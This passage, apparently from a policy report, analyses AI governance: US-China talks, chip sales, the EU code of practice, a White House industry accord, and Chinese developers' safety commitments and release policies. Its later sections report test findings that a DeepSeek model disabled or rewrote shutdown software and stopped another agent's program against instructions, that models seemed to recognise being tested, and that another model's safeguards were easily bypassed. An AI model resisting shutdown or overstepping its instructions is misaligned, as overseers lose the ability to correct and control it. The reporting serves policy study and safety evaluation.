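Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to negotiate some of these harder limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his goal of agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire would still keep export controls out of the talks, so China would get American safety limits in return for its own, but not more access to chips. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now, because China is near enough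 to the lead to believe it can catch up.

Amodei has proposed reaching limits more gradually. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

Sceptics think China would break any such agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), argues that Beijing favours arms control for two reasons: American courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party ensured that Chinese companies did not, and China, being behind, benefits from any rule that slows everyone else down. They add that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack hours later, leaving nothing for an inspector to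 see.

The last point is a good argument against limits on how people use a model. It is weaker against limits on training, which requires large data centres that inspectors could visit, though only after the years of preparation that Harack and colleagues expect. The charge of cheating also matters much less for a warning channel. If China reported only half of its incidents, the United States would still know more than it does now and would not have given up any capability in return.

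The Los Angeles Times raises a more practical worry, that China will say it is behind in AI to win concessions. It compares the talks with China's entry into the World Trade Organization, on terms that Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. An exchange of warnings gives China little opportunity to bargain this way, but a negotiation over chips would give it more.

### Chip sales to China

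The United States has already sold China some of the chips it wants, so the sales test whether Washington would ask for safety commitments in return. In December 2025 the chipmaker AMD said it had licences to ship certain MI308 chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15% on them, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Nvidia was then lobbying for permission to sell its more powerful H200. By November 2026, Chinese companies could buy the H200 under licence, and it was the most advanced chip available to them.

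The known condition in AMD's case was a payment. There is no public sign that Washington asked the Chinese government or the buyers of either chip to test models, report incidents or accept inspection of their AI work. The licences may restrict who can use the chips, as the UAE's did, but that would not make a model trained on those chips any safer. The United States apparently did not try to trade chips for safety commitments, so these sales do not show that such a deal would fail.

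It may have missed the best time to try. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's account of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had warned a year earlier that China would not accept degraded chips. Xi still made looser controls one of his main requests in September, so China evidently wants better chips than the H200, and the United States is least willing to sell those.

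Washington has also tightened its controls during the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department imposed new restrictions that also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In an article in early September, Xiao had urged both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Five days later, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. Neither step stopped the meetings that followed, which suggests that China values the talks for their own sake, though it may have said less in them than it otherwise would have.

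### Each government stays out of the other's arrangements

The United States has itself stayed out of some AI commitments. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement was not binding and required no inspections, so the burden of complying can hardly explain the American refusal. Vice President J.D. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

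China has been an outsider for a different reason. It was not among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to share research and testing methods. That kept China out of the kind of technical exchange that Sheehan now recommends.

China has since set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and launched in Shanghai a year later. In September 2026 Roytburg put its membership at 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in control. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

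Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to set the rules and spread technology to friendly countries. According to Xiao, some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on the AI supply chain. O'Keefe had warned that China might offer poorer countries technology on easier terms than a Western coalition would, and the new organisation gives it a way to do that. If China does, the organisation will compete for members with any coalition that makes inspection a condition of access to chips.

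Each country would probably be reluctant to join a body that the other founded and leads. The incident channel at least avoids that obstacle, because the two governments set it up together and neither has to accept the other's rules to use it.

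## Meta and xAI before the European code and the White House accord

The United States and China can each decline to join a body that the other leads, but a company must obey the law wherever it wants to sell. The European Union used this leverage in its AI Act, which sets duties for every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. It also endorsed a voluntary code of practice as the simplest way to meet those duties. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to sign one of its three chapters. Fourteen months later both companies signed a much weaker American text, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted.

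### What the European code requires

General-purpose models are the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code for developers of these models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters apply to any such developer. Under the transparency chapter, signatories describe each model on a standard form and give the information on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the copyright chapter, they adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

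The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. AI News gives an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 4, five times the threshold. The procedure in the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is roughly this:

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office access to it.
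2. It assesses each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Independent outside evaluators normally do some of the testing.
3. It adds safeguards, protects the model's parameters against theft, and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it.
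5. It reports serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The code therefore combines an information-sharing commitment with some verification, though the regulator still relies heavily on what developers write. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results itself.

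According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that signatories' openness earns them more trust. The Act also requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing brings no money or special access to customers, so V in the participation condition is small, but C is also small because the law already requires much of the same work.

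### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the European code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). According to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, he argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, contained measures that went far beyond the Act, and would throttle AI development in Europe. He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the rules.

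Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. Independent evaluation is a plausible example, since the Act requires developers to test their most advanced models but does not explicitly require outsiders to take part. His complaint about uncertainty also has some basis. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the "state of the art" in managing risk, which will change as research advances. But a company that refuses to sign faces a different uncertainty, because it must guess what other evidence the AI Office will accept.

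Google had similar worries and signed anyway. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, but hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools. Concern about slower development therefore can't fully explain Meta's decision not to sign.

On 31 July xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright terms an overreach. The European Commission lists xAI separately from the full signatories and notes that the company must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

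Because the code's chapters could be signed separately, a company that rejected the copyright terms could still commit to risk assessments and incident reports, which matter more for preventing a disaster. Meta could have done this but has not, so its objections probably extend to the safety chapter.

Meta did sign a different EU code in July 2026, on labelling AI-generated content, whose first list of signatories had more than 180 names, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That code covers labels and machine-readable marks, so signing it does not show outsiders how Meta tests its models for dangerous abilities.

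### What a non-signatory still owes

Refusing the code does not exempt Meta from the Act. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to regulators and to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents. When Meta refused to sign, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies that comply by other means "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny".

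A developer that rejects the European code has nearly the same obligations as one that signs, whereas India had none under the NPT because it had never joined. The developer can avoid these obligations only by keeping its models out of the EU and losing its customers there. It may still gain time, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025.

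### The Commission's powers and their first use

For a year the duties on general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. That changed on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes powers of increasing severity:

1. The Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance.
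2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can order the developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can be fined just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. For a company of Meta's size, 3% of turnover is several billion euros.

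The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. One set asked about security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that the office expected developers to have signed the code or to be following its three chapters in another way.

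The Commission has used its lightest power, requesting information, against non-signatories. It has not published a list of recipients, but its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory of the code. There is no public confirmation that Meta or xAI received a request. By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers.

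OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies questioned most visibly, both signed the code. They had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and in November the Commission asked them how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, but the Commission has not said whether it asked Meta the same questions. The EU has opened a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after sexually explicit fake images appeared on X.

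Signing the code also does not guarantee compliance. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summaries of their training data, although OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code. Some small open-source teams had published theirs.

The AI Office may struggle to pursue all of them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Enforcement also carries political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to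 retaliate. Meta will worry less about the large maximum fine if it expects Brussels to avoid another fight.

### The White House accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the American text began with a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat beside him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

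Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording, which describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
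2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

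Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Reluctance to accept outside evaluators probably does not explain this, because both companies had already signed the stricter European code.

| Company | European code | White House accord |
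|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed, reportedly drafted by its chief executive |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | All three chapters | Attended the lunch, did not sign |

The accord's original text had no timetable. A week after the signing, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that a new federal task force on AI had no stated role in enforcing the accord. But on 3 December 2026 members of the task force met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended on its behalf. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By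 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

### Two kinds of outside check

| | European code and AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Optional code, binding duties | None |
| Drafting | 13 independent experts | Reportedly Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators and the AI Office | An auditor that the company hires |
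| Who receives the results | The AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | No duty to report |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The accord provides for verification without information-sharing. An auditor who found that a company's controls don't work could tell only the board without breaking any promise. The European regulator learns less first-hand than an auditor, because it mostly reads what developers send, but it can demand more information and publish its decisions.

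As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that Meta had let an outsider check anything new under the accord. It had until the end of the month to hire its auditor. An auditor with proper access could examine how Meta controls its models during training, which outside testing can't reveal. That would be a real change for Meta, which in 2025 turned down a code requiring independent evaluation.

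The auditor's independence will need monitoring, since Meta will choose and pay the auditor and presumably decide what it sees. The board committee is also a weaker safeguard at Meta than at most companies, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

Some of what outsiders know about Meta's safety work predates the accord. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the company promised to publish a framework for severe risks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Meta among the developers that had disclosed tests in which a model reached beyond its test environment. The AI Office could ask for much more than either disclosure contained, even without Meta's signature.

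### Wide membership on weak terms

A simple explanation is that Meta refused the European code because complying would have been a burden, and signed the White House accord because it required little. This is consistent with economic models of pollution treaties. The accord also required little of other signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators. Signatories may also have gained some protection from regulation. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

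The accord has only a small advantage in membership. Five model developers signed it, not counting Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and four of the five had already signed the European safety chapter. Assuming each developer matters equally, an agreement with five members does more good than one with four only if it achieves more than 4/5 as much per member. The accord probably falls well short of that, because it has no regulator, incident reports or penalties. If one careless developer could cause most of the harm, bringing in the last outsider might matter more than strict terms for the rest, although a careless developer is also the most likely to choose a lenient auditor.

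Companies can sign both the European code and the White House accord, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so in full. A weak accord therefore does little harm in Europe, where the law applies regardless. It could do more harm in the United States if Congress treats it as a reason not to legislate.

Zuckerberg defends the accord by saying it "is a start". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and the December deadlines show that the terms can become more specific within weeks. The precedents for larger improvements are mixed. The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs became much stricter within three years, but the monitoring at Yongbyon never expanded.

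The companies in the accord have agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, but a company that dislikes a new standard can ignore it without losing anything. In this respect the accord is more like the Yongbyon deal than the Montreal Protocol, since North Korea could refuse wider monitoring and keep receiving oil.

Pressure to tighten the terms would therefore have to come from outside the group, and some exists. Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten American voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI rules, and Democrats won Congress in November partly because of worries about AI and data centres. The accord could make a law easier to pass, because a company that has already hired an auditor and built a safety team has less to lose from a rule requiring them. Congress could then add what the accord lacks, such as requirements to send the auditor's findings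 to a regulator and report serious incidents.

That is a better argument for the accord than the hope that its members will tighten it themselves, but the argument depends on the companies doing more than they did before. The minimum standards due in January will be early evidence of whether they are. Since the companies are setting these standards themselves, they could simply write down their existing practice.

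## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers outside the international commitments

Most Chinese developers did not join the first international AI safety commitments, but later signed similar ones at home. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the domestic AI Safety Commitments, which a state think tank had drafted.

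### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese version

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) shows that the two texts overlap heavily. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to look for severe threats, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up an internal organisation responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

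The important difference between the two texts is risk thresholds. Seoul signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable and what they will do if a model reaches that level. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or release the model. Singer does not list thresholds among the promises the two texts share. Without a threshold, a company can test a model, find it dangerous, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

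The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer doubts that they stayed away for lack of interest. He says a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches a domestic version before it converges with a foreign one. But the burden of the commitments may have mattered too, since the companies accepted the less demanding promises and apparently left out the one that could stop a release.

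Neither text gives anyone the right to check whether a signatory is keeping its promises.

### A counterpart for foreign institutes

Since February 2025, foreign governments that want to discuss these risks with China have been able to talk to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

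In mid-2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have the means to test models itself. A foreign institute could therefore compare methods with it, but probably could not get test results for a particular DeepSeek model. Singer and colleagues find CnAISDA's claim to government support credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship, and they suspect that Beijing backs it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. An institute with that purpose would still be useful, because when official talks lapse, experts who already know each other can restart a conversation faster than diplomats who don't.

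### What the Chinese state already receives

Chinese developers that are absent from foreign commitments still share information with their own government. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" have had to assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. By April 2025 the regulator's register held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. The register was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month.

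The authorities publish lists of approved services but not the assessments, and they often give rejected applicants almost no explanation. A foreign government can learn from the lists that a chatbot passed, but not which dangers the assessment covered.

The filing rules also had a gap in the area that mattered most to foreigners, the release of open-weight models on international platforms. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that until recently Chinese regulation mainly affected online services inside the country. A company that uploaded a model to an international platform was not offering a service to the Chinese public.

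### 857 releases and 31 sets of safety results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released over several years. It found them for 31 models, the 3.6% that Actualno reports.

The count measures publication, not testing, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has tested in private or not at all. In September 2025, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. DeepSeek published nothing about the evaluation. *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported no sign that the company had tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it that December.

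SemiAnalysis's figure also gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship model. A company that tested its best model thoroughly and then released twenty smaller versions without separate results would score about 5%. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so the figure cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, though they probably do for their flagship models. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, told the South China Morning Post that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk reports, partly because this helps them raise money. She said Chinese companies keep quiet because Beijing is watchful about AI risks and bad news could hurt market confidence. If she is right, Chinese companies might share more if they were promised confidentiality than if they were asked to publish.

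### Fangcun tests a DeepSeek model without asking

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the interface open to any developer. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access. The model was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release.

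It did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several tests, including scenarios that tempt a model to use blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. During one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

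Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. This could bias the results either way, because a model might behave better when it appears to be under test, or take less care when nothing real appears to be at stake. The gap between 39% and 2% is more informative than either number alone, provided that the model recognised both kinds of test about equally often.

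Foreign governments can also evaluate a developer's models without its permission if the weights are public. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month the model was released, and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier.

### What consent adds

DeepSeek consented to one evaluation, paying Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to examine the August version of V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. Concordia judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma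 mänsklig kontroll* (2026).

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's safety filters and in 12% with them. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights run the model without them.

An outsider could probably have run much the same comparison with a download and an account. Consent is most valuable before release, when the developer can still fix or withhold a model, but Concordia published its report more than three months after this model came out. Tencent made better use of consent in November. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that the company had Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice assess its Hy4 model before releasing the weights.

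| | Outside testing without consent | Testing with consent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek example | Fangcun, V4.1 Flash; CAISI, V4 Pro | Concordia, V4 Pro |
| Earliest possible time | On release | During training |
| Behaviour of a released model | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased models and internal use | No | If the developer agrees |
| Developer can stop it | Hardly, once weights are public | Yes |

Consent also raises questions about the evaluators' independence. Concordia has cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it judges. Fangcun has some conflict of interest too, since it has worked with Tencent, one of DeepSeek's competitors. A foreign government that distrusts both can repeat their tests on the open weights, which protects it better than any promise about fees.

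Outsiders can test how a released model behaves without the developer's consent, but those tests cannot show whether thieves could steal DeepSeek's next model from its servers.

### When DeepSeek will withhold a model's weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy in the transparency section of its website. It covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three levels in each area. It says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now approve models separately for its online service and for download. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the Chinese journalist Cheng Qian (程, 2026).

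| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Matches or beats that model, but not the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, committee approval |
| L3 | Matches or beats the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

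A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). For L2 models, DeepSeek will prefer safeguards that still work after someone has downloaded the weights, and will consider releasing the models in stages.

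DeepSeek judges the safety margin itself. An ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product, must approve any L2 or L3 release. The committee may but need not invite outside experts. DeepSeek gives no numerical limit for the margin, relies mainly on expert judgement, and does not promise to publish the analysis. It separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but the committee includes product and operations staff, who presumably want the release to go ahead.

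The policy contains a more useful information-sharing commitment. Each model's published description is to confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outsiders), and explain the decision to release. If DeepSeek does this for every release, it will publish much more than was usual in the SemiAnalysis count.

Because the levels are relative, a model can drop a level without becoming safer. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model slightly better at cyberattacks than any that people can download, which puts it at L2. If Moonshot, another Chinese developer, then releases the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's unchanged model falls to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. Relative levels are reasonable for a single release, since a model weaker than one already available adds little danger, but they let the least careful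 developer set the standard for everyone else. DeepSeek partly recognises this problem by requiring its evaluators to record a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as the risk it adds on its own.

Concordia's results suggest that the current V4 Pro would be at L1 throughout, so the restraint DeepSeek promised in its policy would not have delayed the model.

If DeepSeek ever withholds the weights of an L3 model, outside testing will become harder. Fangcun and CAISI could still open an account, but they could not remove the filters or run the model on their own machines, and this would be the DeepSeek model they most wanted to examine. A developer that withholds weights for safety could compensate by giving selected testers access without the filters. DeepSeek's policy, as described in the press, does not include such a promise.

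The policy's status is also unclear. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) linked to the document on 4 December. The same day, Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and quoted from copies that users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or reconsidering the policy.

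### Why DeepSeek changed course

There is no sign that any foreign government offered DeepSeek a concession for the policy, so something else must have moved it.

Foreign bans are a weak explanation for the policy on withholding weights. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted the DeepSeek app soon after it became famous in January 2025, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, but their concern was how it handled users' data. Withholding weights doesn't address that concern, and the policy came almost two years later. More recent American criticism is closer to the policy's subject. *Red Lines*, an American report from June 2026, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls them a serious threat to national security.

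European law is a more plausible source of foreign pressure. DeepSeek's four risk areas are almost the same as those in the EU's code of practice, which also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and the model details that DeepSeek promises to publish, such as parameter count and licence terms, resemble those on the European documentation form. The timing also fits, since the Commission said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information. But it did not name them, and DeepSeek could have picked up the vocabulary from Concordia's framework without any pressure from the EU.

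Actualno instead attributes the policy partly to Chinese regulators. In September 2026, China's standards committee officially warned for the first time, in a new version of its AI safety framework, that the most powerful models might evade safeguards and resist being shut down. That summer, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* had already reported signs of graduated state rules for open-weight releases. Alibaba and Tencent also recently reduced the cyberattack abilities of their advanced open-weight models, and companies that change course together may be responding to the same regulator. However, Xi Jinping called in July for China to encourage open source, and a month later Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, observed that the open releases had continued.

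DeepSeek also has commercial reasons not to offer its best model for download. Businesses that cannot download it may have to rent it from DeepSeek, as the Russian edition of Inc. points out, though they could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek recently raised about $15 billion, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, and its new investors will presumably want income from the models. A reputation for safety could also help it sell abroad.

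Growing capability could be the explanation even though DeepSeek's flagship was eight months behind the frontier in April. DeepSeek grades each risk area separately, and a model can be mediocre overall but dangerous in one area. it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* reports that the August version had mixed benchmark results but was impressive at finding security flaws. The private evaluation reported in September 2025 also suggests that DeepSeek was looking into these dangers before the latest regulatory pressure.

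Capability and regulation together explain the timing best. A company that expects its next model to be good at hacking, and regulators in Brussels and Beijing to ask about it, has good reason to write down its rules beforehand. The evidence does not yet show which mattered more, but several developments could:

- If DeepSeek withholds a model but releases a version with weaker hacking skills, as Alibaba and Tencent have done, fear of misuse is the likelier motive. If it keeps weights back when its own tests show little danger, and sells access instead, commercial interest is.
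- A Chinese rule with similar levels, or the adoption of such levels by developers with few foreign customers, would point to Beijing. If Moonshot released an equally capable model without restrictions and suffered no penalty, that would count against a state requirement.
- If DeepSeek received one of the Commission's requests and cited the policy in its answer, European law probably mattered.
- If DeepSeek reposts the document, any changes may reveal who objected to the original.

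## Where AI capability escapes territorial commitments

Nuclear safeguards are designed for work that happens at a known site and needs a scarce material that inspectors can weigh, with one state controlling both the site and the material. If uranium goes missing from a Brazilian plant, ABACC's inspectors can notice the shortage. Even a secret programme like Iraq's needed uranium and somewhere to process it.

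In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good guide to writing AI rules but not to enforcing them, because AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent from all over the world. He overstates how widely computing power is spread, since the largest training runs need thousands of chips from very few factories. But he is right about finished models. A model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by finding that something is missing, as they can with uranium.

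### Nobody can recall released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company disabled them for everyone. Such an order could not work on an open-weight model, because each copy runs on someone else's computer, where the developer cannot see it.

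GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a recent example. The US government's AI testing centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete working exploits, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic, a competitor, found that users could easily get round the model's safeguards, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Even if Z.ai promised to report every serious incident, it would not hear about most attacks by people who had downloaded the model.

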